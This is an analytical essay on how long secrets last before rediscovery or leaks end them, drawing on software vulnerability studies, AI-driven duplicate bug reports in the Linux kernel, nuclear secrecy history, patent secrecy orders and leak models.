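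The agreement is partly luck, though. Once a maker has published a fix, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the Harvard count of duplicates effectively stops then. The window, *u*, is the time it takes to release a fix, which is probably much less than a year for most flaws. One person connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that it could be as short as seven days for open-source projects. If the typical window was three months, which is only a guess, the half-life of a reported flaw would have been little more than a year.

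A difference of that size would make sense, because the studies looked at different kinds of flaws and different finders. BUSBY's highly skilled researchers chose flaws that they could turn into working tools for governments, while the Harvard records include any serious flaw that anyone reported, whether or not an attacker could easily have used it. In the RAND study, a private group found the flaw first and the public found it later, while in the Harvard study the two finders could be anyone, including the maker's own staff. Neither study compared two rival agencies, whose searches might overlap more because they want the same things, or less because neither needs more than a few flaws in any one product.

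Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes that pay people to report flaws, also suggest that difficulty matters. Herr and colleagues report that 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent in the next two categories. This reverses the pattern for proteins, where important discoveries had more rivals, perhaps because the most dangerous flaws are harder to find. Ablon and Bogart found no type of flaw that lasted longer than others, but with only 63 rediscoveries they would have missed all but large differences.

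A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools from the National Security Agency, exposing a small part of an actual government stockpile. According to Herr and colleagues, someone else had already discovered one of the five serious vulnerabilities among them. This would be a rate of 20 per cent, but nobody outside the agency knows how long it had held the flaws or what share of its stockpile they represented.

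### Do the easy flaws run out?

If flaws differ in difficulty, λ should fall as the easy ones are found, and the Android data seem to show this. In the first version of the Harvard study, 13.9 per cent of Android flaws had a second finder within 60 days, 20 per cent within 90 days and just over 21 per cent within 120 days.

The rate at which flaws gained a second finder dropped sharply after the first 90 days. The share without a second finder fell from 100 to 86.1 per cent in the first 60 days, equivalent to a λ of 0.91 a year, and to 80 per cent in the next 30 days, a λ of 0.89. In the 30 days after that, it fell only to about 79 per cent, a λ of 0.15. If the first rate had continued, 60 per cent of the flaws would have had a second finder within a year, but about 22 per cent did.

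These dates are approximate because Google supplied the Android data by calendar month. The revised study gives the same 13.9 per cent for "one month". But the flattening is too large for rounding to explain.

The flattening could still be due entirely to fixes, rather than to easy flaws running out. If Google had fixed most of the flaws within three or four months, people would have stopped reporting them at about that time, however easy they were to find. This is truncation again, and the published rates do not show how many flaws were still unfixed at each date. If fixes explain all of the flattening, the early rate is the true one, and half of these flaws would have had a second finder within nine months if they had stayed unfixed.

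The RAND data offer a better test, since a maker cannot deliberately fix a flaw that it doesn't know about. Others found 26 of BUSBY's secrets in their first year and 37 in all later years combined. Adjusted for how long each flaw was observed, λ was about 0.23 in the first year and 0.115 after that. Chance alone would seldom produce such a difference in a sample of this size. Ablon and Bogart judged the rate to be roughly constant because the margin of error in any single year was wide, but they noted that their constant-rate curve overestimated survival in the first two years.

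People therefore seem to find easy flaws first. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which used the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws in Chromium and Firefox were to find, also concluded that finding and fixing flaws makes it harder for attackers to discover more. But the rediscovery rate in BUSBY's stockpile only halved after a year, whereas in the Android data it fell to a sixth of its earlier level within a month. Fixes probably caused most of the Android drop. A flaw that a government has kept secret for a year is therefore more likely to stay secret than a new one, but its remaining half-life is still only about six years.

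### Since AI systems joined the search

All these figures describe a time when people looked for flaws by reading code or running fuzzers. By 2026, AI models could do much of this work. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the open-source operating system, described the change in a message that Willison (2026) reproduced in April. About two years earlier, the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week. It was now getting five to ten a day, and most were correct. Tarreau wrote that two people were also reporting the same bug every day, found with the same or slightly different tools, which had "never happened before".

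Other projects had the same experience. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws during the embargo, the period when a maker and the first finder keep a flaw quiet while they prepare a fix (email quoted in Bagnall, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that the kernel's security list had become almost unmanageable because of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools" (quoted in Linux Pro Magazine, *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*).

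These are complaints from busy maintainers, not measurements, but Tarreau's numbers allow a rough estimate. If one of each day's five to ten reports repeats another, then 11 to 25 per cent of the flaws have a second finder, about the same share as in the Harvard data. The volume of searching has changed, and the time between the first and second reports probably has too. If the duplicates arrive within a month of the first report, λ is between 1.4 and 3.5 a year, and the half-life is two and a half to six months. If they arrive within a week, the half-life is two and a half to six weeks. Torvalds mentioned people reporting bugs that developers had fixed a week or a month earlier, so some gaps are longer than a week.

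New guidance for the Linux kernel, written by Tarreau, is that bugs found with AI should normally count as public, because several teams tend to find them at nearly the same time, CybersecAsia reported. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) reports the maintainers' reasoning that keeping a flaw secret has little benefit if several researchers can find it with commonly available tools. The private list is now mainly for serious flaws that attackers could readily use. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes public reporting of AI-found bugs as a formal requirement.

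The old half-life of about five years therefore no longer holds for flaws that widely available AI tools can find. Their half-life is probably weeks or months. The Linux reports contain no information about flaws that the tools miss, since nobody has reported them. Some of those may stay secret as long as they would have in 2016, or longer if researchers now spend their time checking what the models find.

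An agency can't assume that its own flaws are of this harder kind just because its experts needed months to find them. If BUSBY discovered a flaw in 2010 and nobody else had found it by 2016, the flaw had survived six years of searching by people and fuzzers. That shows it was hard for them to find, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI model would find it hard. If the flaw is still in the code, anyone who searches that code with a new model has a new chance of finding it.

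## What makes others find a secret sooner or later?

How soon outsiders find a secret depends on how many of them are looking and on each one's chance of success. If *n* teams search independently and each has a small chance *q* of succeeding in a year, the rediscovery rate is roughly

λ = *nq*.

If ten teams each have a 2 per cent chance a year of finding a secret, λ is 0.2 a year and the secret's half-life is 3.5 years. Halving either the number of teams or each team's chance doubles the half-life to 6.9 years. Merton's condition, that a discovery is inevitable only if enough competent people work on it, covers both the number of teams and each team's chance.

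Secrecy can change *n* and *q* in either direction. The table lists the main influences and how good the evidence is for each.

| What changes | Probable effect on λ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The result looks important | Higher: more teams, perhaps working faster | Measured in structural biology |
| Somebody proves that it can be done | Higher | Single cases |
| Papers on a busy subject suddenly stop | Higher, if outsiders notice | One case |
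| Outsiders cannot build on earlier results | Lower | Single cases, plus measurements of how far separated scientists drift apart |
| Rivals do not hear that somebody has finished | Slightly higher: they keep searching | Measured for patents |

### Important results attract more teams

Biologists can often tell in advance which proteins matter. The structure of a protein that many papers have already discussed will probably earn more citations than the structure of an obscure one. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated how promising 20,434 proteins had looked before anyone solved their structures. They predicted how highly cited each structure would be, using a model that selected from more than 4,000 characteristics, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers.

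Among proteins solved by ordinary university and company laboratories, about 6 per cent of the unpromising ones involved a race between teams, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for promising ones. If news took equally long to spread in both groups, λ was about two-thirds higher for the promising proteins, and a secret about one of them would have had a half-life about 40 per cent shorter. The true effect of importance could well be larger, because the model explained only 18 per cent of the variation in citations and so only roughly measures how promising biologists thought each protein was at the time.

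Publicly funded consortia, which set out to cover neglected proteins, had fewer rivals. Only 3 per cent of their structures were in races, compared with 8 per cent of those from other laboratories.

Teams also finished promising proteins about two and a half months sooner than unpromising ones, which typically took 1.8 years from collecting the data to depositing the structure. This result is less certain, because the difference shrank and lost its statistical significance when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist. Faster laboratories may have picked more promising proteins. The records also leave out the time spent growing crystals, which can be the longest step.

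A survey experiment gives more direct evidence that rivalry speeds people up. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. Those told they almost certainly had a rival expected to finish in 11 months, while those told a rival was unlikely expected to take 17. If real teams responded as strongly, *q* would rise by about half. Outsiders who suspect that a secret project exists might therefore work faster, even if they learn nothing about its results.

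Because of this haste, the structures of promising proteins scored about 0.7 of a standard deviation lower on an index of quality. A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does but too poor for designing a drug. Similarly, a rival who rushes to match a secret may at first have only a crude version of it.

Researchers in other fields gave similar answers, but the link between a project's promise and the competition they expected was strongest in structural biology. Hill and Stein think important problems attract rivals only where researchers agree on which problems matter and can predict their importance. Both are easier with a list of unsolved proteins than in a search for new lines of inquiry. This fits Clancy's view that when an idea's value emerges later, few other researchers would have found it if its discoverer had not.

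### Proof that something can be done

When the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, it showed physicists everywhere that such a weapon would work. That autumn, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The War Department disagreed with them about what they should publish. Some former bomb scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept".

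Proof of this kind can affect both *n* and *q*. A laboratory that thinks a project has a one-in-five chance of being possible should expect five times as much from it once somebody shows that it works. More laboratories will then think it worth trying, and those already trying will be less likely to give up.

In the 1960s, the Nth Country Experiment at what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested whether a few capable physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons could use this knowledge and unclassified sources to produce a credible design. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American analysts wanted to know how many other countries might follow.

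According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified records of the experiment, the laboratory chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had to avoid classified information and could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer by facial expression. The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work took until the spring of 1967. Because the physicists worked part-time, it used about three person-years.

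The team compared itself with the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who had more people, more experience and some of the best physicists in the world. The team had "the advantages of knowing that a bomb could be built" and of twenty years of published research. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages, because it included no second team that had the literature but did not know a bomb was possible.

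People at the laboratory disagreed about whether the design would have worked. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes a critique by two laboratory experts, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who found that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the team's and thought the team's confidence in its result was unwarranted. But James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, called the experiment a success when he introduced briefings on it, and Dobson later recalled Frank telling him that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The design probably would have worked, but government censors have removed the details that outsiders would need to check.

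Even a complete success would have been a limited test. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had a weapons laboratory's computers. One team succeeding after three years is very weak evidence about *q*. If the chance of success was constant over time, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.01 to 1.2 a year.

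Working out a design on paper is also nothing compared with producing the nuclear material and building the device, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Weekly Document 8* (2012). The experiment's report estimated that the necessary plants would cost about $60 million, need several hundred staff, and cost about $10 million a year to run. Secrecy about the design could therefore fail without many new countries getting a bomb. As with the hydrogen bomb, much depended on when a government decided to fund the work.

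### When physicists stopped publishing

News that uranium nuclei could split, releasing energy, reached New York in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. If each splitting nucleus released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the process might power a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results among themselves. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", as he thought a chain reaction unlikely.

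On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on fission, and promised to send a cable if physicists in New York agreed on any restrictions. Weeks passed without one, so the French assumed nothing had come of the idea. In March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing by the middle of the month.

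Weart found that Joliot-Curie's group and Fermi were the only ones trying this experiment, though both believed that laboratories everywhere were trying it. So they greatly overestimated *n*, which made secrecy seem more hopeless than it was. But two teams were enough to produce the result twice within weeks, because both had the skill and equipment the experiment needed.

Szilard persuaded Fermi to hold back the Columbia papers, and he and several friends began to organise a wider agreement. Scientists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go privately to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed to help, though Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

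Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that papers passed around four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands.

Accounts differ on what finally settled the French decision. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, mentions a letter in an American journal, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart instead points to a news agency report that wrongly implied a Washington laboratory had already published the French result. In either case, the French had reason to think that others were not keeping quiet.

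A pact like Szilard's is fragile even if most of its members are reliable. If ten laboratories each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping to it, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is only 35 per cent.

The French estimate of the number of neutrons, published on 22 April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries. Publication raised *n* by giving governments a reason to search.

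Physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. American physicists mostly kept publishing until the spring of 1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed that journals send sensitive papers to a committee of scientists. In June, a paper from Berkeley containing an important step towards a bomb drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped Breit's case. Within weeks, American physicists were censoring all their own work on fission without a government order.

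The best evidence that this silence slowed anyone down concerns carbon. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that it absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but eventually agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. Later in 1940, German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It would at least have given the Germans a reason to check their result. But this is one measurement in one project, and nobody can know what other difficulties the Germans would have met.

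Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had worked on fission before the war, noticed that recent American, British and German journals no longer mentioned the subject. He correctly inferred from this silence that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort, as Abraham Pais recounts in the letter *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (1990). That November Stalin consulted four senior scientists and decided to start a project.

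Flerov's letter may have had little to do with this decision. Igor Golovin, who took part in the Soviet programme, told an interviewer that it was unclear what had made Moscow reconsider, though the letter might have played some role. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies had already reported large British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. The case is good evidence that an alert specialist can infer secret work from a gap in the journals, but it does little to show that Flerov's inference gave the Soviet Union a bomb any sooner.

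A halt in publication reveals more when the field had been publishing often. If a field averages five papers a month, published at random times, the chance of a month with none is 0.7 per cent. If it averages five a year, the chance is 66 per cent, and nobody would notice. In early 1939, Szilard's plan would have left a smaller gap than the censorship of 1940 did, because fewer papers on fission had appeared. The war also gave an innocent explanation for missing papers. The New York Review of Books notes in an article on the Soviet bomb that Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists were doing other war work.

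### Scientists who lose touch

The carbon case suggests that outsiders may be slower to find a secret when they can't read each other's results. Clancy describes two studies of what happens when whole scientific communities lose contact.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the First World War, which separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and its partners. Journals from the other side arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent. To find out whether the two sides still worked on the same things, the study translated paper titles into English and compared each with the five most similar titles from either side. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to its closest matches from the Central Powers as to its closest American matches. The similarity to enemy papers then declined, relative to the others,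 in every year of the war. It stopped declining once contact resumed, but did not fully recover.

If scientists who are cut off move to different problems, fewer of them search for any particular result that the other side has, which would lower *n*. But the study measured the drift in topics and did not count rediscoveries. Loss of contact may not explain all of the drift, since governments at war also ask scientists to work on different things.

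The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012) describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability in Moscow from the 1930s and attracted some of the best young Soviet mathematicians, including Vladimir Arnold. Americans did much less work in the fields Kolmogorov and Arnold developed than one would expect from the size of American mathematics. A discovery can therefore draw more researchers into its field, but mostly those who hear of it.

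When contact between American and Soviet mathematicians resumed around 1990, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody in America had been able to help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems like it. American citations to Soviet papers also rose sharply.

This is roughly what a low rediscovery rate would produce. Suppose Soviet mathematicians made discoveries at a steady pace for forty years, no news of them got out, and Americans had a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of finding each one. At the end of the forty years, Americans would still be missing 58 to 69 per cent of the discoveries. If the chance were 10 per cent a year, they would be missing only about a quarter.

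Nobody has counted how many Soviet results the Americans were missing. Borjas and Doran found that the arrival of Soviet mathematics changed the total number of American papers and their citations surprisingly little. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that Americans may have found them independently. He proposes checking how many of the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had an American equivalent. This would be one of the few direct measurements of λ for important results.

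### Patents and secrecy orders

Secrecy also works against its owner because rivals who would have stopped on hearing of a success carry on. In the best measurement of this effect, Lück and colleagues found that conflicting patent applications fell by 5 to 15 per cent once the United States published applications earlier. This means that keeping applications confidential for longer had produced 5 to 18 per cent more conflicting applications. The effect is modest, and part of the fall may have come from applicants who read an earlier patent and adjusted their claims to avoid it. For most secrets, the number of people who want the result probably matters much more.

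A government can also stop some rediscoveries from becoming public. Under a patent secrecy order, the US patent office withholds an application because a government agency believes disclosure would harm national security. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the system took shape during the Second World War, and the main board acting for the armed services requested more than 41,000 orders over forty years. The number in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades.

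Many patent secrecy orders cover inventions that belong to the armed services or their contractors, but some apply to private inventors who have never seen classified information. If such an inventor independently finds something the military already has, an order can keep the second discovery secret. It cannot stop an inventor abroad, or one who publishes without seeking a patent, from revealing it.

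These orders mainly keep the explanation of an invention secret, which can matter more than hiding the invention itself. During the Second World War, the Navy developed a paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed, instead of docking every six months or so. A Navy patent lawyer later testified that he could hand anyone a barrel of it and they would not work out within a reasonable time how to make it. The patent application, however, contained "the complete story". For a secret like this, *q* can stay low even after the product is in use.

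The number and length of the secrecy orders don't indicate how long outsiders took to catch up. In November 1963, for example, the government imposed an order on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970, partly because of "the current state of the art", but the order stayed in force until February 1975. Other orders lasted because of a legal accident. In 1951 Congress let them continue until six months after the end of the national emergency President Truman had declared, so some could run without review until 1979.

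## Does rediscovery limit the delay that secrecy can buy?

The strongest official statement that secrecy cannot delay others for long came from the Pentagon's own advisers. Late in 1969 the Defense Science Board set up a Task Force on Secrecy, chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz. Its members included Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. The Pentagon asked how long it could reasonably expect classified information to remain unknown to potential enemies. In July 1970 the task force replied that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and that nobody should rely on vital information staying secret for more than one year.

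The task force called the five years a guess, and its report contains no count of how long past secrets had lasted. Its members also wanted reform and thought the Pentagon could benefit from classifying perhaps 90 per cent less technical information. The case for that is stronger if secrets escape sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy* describes Seitz as an early and incisive critic of government secrecy.

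The report is also inconsistent about how long secrets last. Five years is an average in one passage but close to a maximum in the summary, which says that classified information is unlikely to stay secure that long and that it is more reasonable to assume others will know it in as little as one year. If five years is the average and secrets are lost at a constant rate, 82 per cent survive the first year, 37 per cent survive five years and 14 per cent survive ten.

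On those figures, the one-year rule makes sense even if vital secrets leak no faster than others. A government that can accept only a one-in-five chance of losing a secret should count on keeping it for about 13 months, although the average is five years. The task force may have meant more than this, because it also claimed that nobody had ever kept the truly important discoveries secret. But its two examples were the discoveries that an atomic bomb can work and that hypersonic flight is possible. Anyone who hears of a working bomb or aircraft learns those facts, but not how to build one.

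At the time, the Pentagon downgraded much of its Top Secret technical information to Secret after three years and to Confidential after six, and released it after twelve. By the task force's average, only 9 per cent of it would still have been secret when it was released. The task force recommended automatic release after one to five years instead, unless changed circumstances clearly required an extension.

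The task force's five-year figure covers every way of losing a secret, including "independent discovery, clandestine disclosure or other means", so it doesn't estimate how long rediscovery alone takes. One of the task force's main examples was how quickly the Soviet Union had learned about the wartime bomb project, which it did with a great deal of help from spies.

### Adding leaks to the model

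Let ℓ be the chance per unit of time that a secret leaks, given that it is still secret, and keep λ for the rediscovery rate. If leaks and rediscoveries happen independently, a secret survives to time *t* only by escaping both, with probability

S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*) × e^(−ℓ*t*) = e^(−(λ + ℓ)*t*).

The rates of rediscovery and leaking add together. If the rediscovery rate λ is 0.1 a year, a secret that only rediscovery can end lasts ten years on average. A leak rate of 0.2 a year raises the total to 0.3 and cuts the average to 3.3 years, and rediscovery then ends only a third of the secrets.

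By the same calculation, a mean life of five years implies a total loss rate of 0.2 a year. If leaks caused half of the losses, the mean wait for rediscovery alone would be ten years, and if they caused three-quarters, it would be twenty. The task force did not separate leaks from rediscovery in its estimate, so its five years is best read as a lower bound on the mean wait for rediscovery. For comparison, the withheld findings with known dates had a median wait of 12 to 16 years, though that sample is small and has its own biases.

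Business secrets seem to leak sooner. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and that information about how the product or process worked generally leaked within about a year. If a year is the mean, the leak rate is about 1 a year, five times the total rate implied by the Pentagon's advisers. Companies have weaker defences than weapons laboratories because they cannot imprison employees who talk, and rivals can buy their products and take them apart.

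### How many people know?

Leaks also depend on how many people share the secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled this in order to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon come apart. Suppose that *N* people know a secret and each has a chance *p* of giving it away in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

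Φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

and the chance that the secret is out by time *t* is 1 − e^(−Φ*t*). When *pN* is small, Φ is close to *pN*, so twice as many people leak twice as fast.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | *p*, per million people per year |
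|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Using the lowest figure, Grimes calculated that a group of more than about 2,500 people could not keep the risk of exposure below 5 per cent for five years. The limit was 1,257 people for ten years and 125 for a century. With the FBI figure, the limits would be 42 people for five years and 21 for ten.

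Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out an error in Grimes's model of groups that shrink as their members die. Grimes had multiplied the current leak rate by the whole time elapsed. The calculated chance that a secret had already come out could therefore fall as people died, even though an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Because the leak rate changes, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, integrated it over time instead, using exp(−∫Φ d*t*). The results for groups of constant size did not change.

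Even after the correction, Φ can never exceed 1, so a secret shared by a million people would, oddly, still last about a year on average. This limit makes little difference for groups of a few hundred.

The data are a bigger problem than the formula. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that the 30,000 figure was the agency's entire workforce, when only hundreds or even tens of people may have known about PRISM. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argued that the three cases had little in common. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly secret from other doctors. Hagen also objected that the sample includes only exposed secrets. Counting too many people makes *p* too low, while leaving out secrets that held makes it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

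Grimes fitted the model in a way that uses little more than one date from each case. Assuming an even chance of exposure after six years gives PRISM a leak rate of about 0.12 a year, whether 30,000 people knew or 300. The number of people matters only when someone applies the result to a group of a different size. Chris Bauch, who had handled the paper for the journal, replied to critics that three estimates were better than none. That is fair, but the estimates differ by a factor of 60, which is too much to help anyone decide how many people to trust with a secret.

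The model still helps separate the risk that a secret's owner can control, leaks by insiders, from the one it can't, rediscovery by outsiders. Suppose λ is 0.1, ℓ is 0.2 and the owner cuts the number of people who know from 1,000 to 100. If the leak rate falls in proportion, to 0.02, the mean life of the secret rises from 3.3 to 8.3 years. Cutting the number to ten people would raise it only to 9.8 years. However good the security, the mean life can't exceed 1/λ, which is ten years here, so in this sense rediscovery does set a limit.

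### An average is not a ceiling

That limit applies only to the average delay. Even at a constant rate of rediscovery, more than a third of secrets outlast the limit, and secrets that are unusually hard to find can last far longer.

Some secrets also cannot be rediscovered. Physicists in another country may work out how a weapon functions, but they cannot learn by experiment what a government has decided to do in a crisis. The task force wanted rigid protection for high-level emergency plans, possibly for a long time. For military operations, which an enemy can watch, it thought frequent changes of pattern gave the best protection. The base rate for discoveries therefore applies only to what outsiders could find by studying the world for themselves.

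### Secrets with several parts or routes

The arithmetic so far treats a secret as one finding. Many capabilities depend on several, and outsiders must then find them all. Suppose a capability needs five separate secrets, each with a mean wait of two years, and outsiders look for all five at once. With five still to find, the first discovery takes 2/5 of a year on average. The next takes 2/4, because only four remain, and so on. The mean time to the whole set is

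2 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 4.6 years.

If outsiders have to find the secrets in order, because each is needed to start on the next, the mean delay is ten years. Sometimes, though, any one of five methods is enough to get the same capability. The rates then add, and the mean delay is 2/5 of a year, or about five months.

| What outsiders must find | Mean wait | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
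|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five routes | 0.4 years | 8% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |
| A single secret | 2 years | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| All five parts, sought at once | 4.6 years | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| All five parts, one after another | 10 years | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | 89% |

The mean wait varies 25-fold across the table, even though every individual secret is equally hard to find. The early years are also much safer when outsiders must find several secrets. In the first year, they have a 39 per cent chance of finding a single secret but only a 1 per cent chance of finding all five.

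Public-key cryptography had several routes, including Merkle's puzzles, the exponential key exchange and RSA, and outsiders needed to find only one of them to end GCHQ's monopoly. Similarly, an attacker needs only one way into a computer. A government may keep a flaw in a widely used program to itself for years, but others may still get in through a different flaw.

The figures for several parts assume that outsiders find each part independently. A team good enough to find three of them may find the other two quickly, and some parts may become obvious once the rest are known. Leaks are a more serious problem. A scientist who changes sides can reveal all five parts at once, so dividing a secret protects it against espionage only if the owner also keeps people who know different parts apart.

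### From knowing to making

A rival who has learned a secret may still be years from using it. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and for the other 14 the study used estimates from the firms that had introduced them. On average, legal imitation took about 70 per cent as long as the original development and cost about 65 per cent as much. But for about half of the products, imitation either took less than 40 per cent as long as the original development or took longer than it.

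Suppose a product took five years to develop and its details leaked a year after launch. A typical imitator would then need three and a half years to copy it, so the first firm would have the market to itself for four and a half years. Secrecy would account for only the first of those years, because the imitator would need the other three and a half to do the work, even knowing it can be done.

For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how from making related products, which patents do not disclose and competitors could not easily get. Even when successful products were patented, competitors had imitated 60 per cent of them within four years, which at a constant rate means a half-life of three years. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation faster and cheaper, because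 the firm would have had to disclose information it was successfully keeping secret.

The Pentagon's advisers drew the same distinction between ideas and production. They wanted basic research and most early development left open, and thought secrecy was most worthwhile near the "blueprint" stage, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. This fits the arithmetic above, because a general principle is one secret, but a production line may depend on dozens of small ones, and a rival has to solve them all before anything works. A rival also needs materials and money, as the Nth Country Experiment showed for nuclear weapons.

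The task force added that any lead would be temporary unless each advance was followed by another. Suppose a laboratory makes an advance every two years and keeps each one to itself for five years on average. It will usually have about two and a half advances that nobody else has. If it stops making new ones, and the chance of losing each remaining secret stays constant, about half will be gone in three and a half years. Much of the advantage that people credit to secrecy may therefore come from continued research, while secrecy determines how many advances ahead the laboratory stays.

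### Will someone find it anyway?

The policy dispute is about whether to withhold dangerous findings at all. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He notes a common presumption in favour of knowledge and its spread. The theory of multiples seems to strengthen that presumption, because if someone will find a result anyway, withholding it deprives other researchers of something useful without preventing any harm.

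The argument that someone will find the result anyway ignores how long that takes. If the total rate of loss is 0.2 a year, publication gives everyone the result an average of five years sooner than silence would. That delay has to be weighed against what the result would do for science and for defence. It may be worth very little or a great deal, and eventual rediscovery doesn't settle which.

The delay also depends on who rediscovers the result and whether they publish it. Suppose that ten teams each have a 2 per cent chance a year of finding it, and that two of them would use it to do harm. The mean wait until any of the ten finds it is five years. If the other eight publish whatever they find, the two dangerous teams will have the result after five years on average. If the other eight keep quiet, or agree not to look, the dangerous teams will have to find it themselves, which will take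 25 years on average.

The claim that silence is pointless can therefore be self-fulfilling. Each of the eight teams may rush to publish because it expects another team to do so. An agreement to stay silent could make the delay five times as long, provided the teams keep to it. Physicists managed such an agreement within one country in 1940, when they censored their own work on fission. Szilard had tried the year before and failed, although he had fewer laboratories to persuade. Restraint also leaves the search to those who refuse to join, who may be the people the others worry about most.

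Publication also reaches people who would never have made the discovery themselves, because they lack the skill or have never thought of looking. The average wait does not capture this effect. For these people λ is close to zero, so publication brings the result forward by far more than five years. Some of them may be unable to use the published result, but following instructions is usually easier than making a discovery.

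The "anyway" argument is much stronger when dangerous people may already have the result, because withholding it may then keep only the defenders ignorant. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, say the factors that decide whether publication helps attackers or defenders more include discovery outside the scientific community and whether an adequate defence is possible. They argue that debates about publishing AI research borrowed their conclusions from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours the defence, and that AI researchers cannot assume the same balance.

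The chance that someone else already knows a secret grows with time. If λ is 0.1 a year, the chance is 10 per cent after one year and 50 per cent after seven. The owner usually can't check, so a secret that seems intact after seven years may be hidden only from the public, because the other side has it too. The case for withholding a result therefore tends to weaken over time, even when nothing visible has changed.

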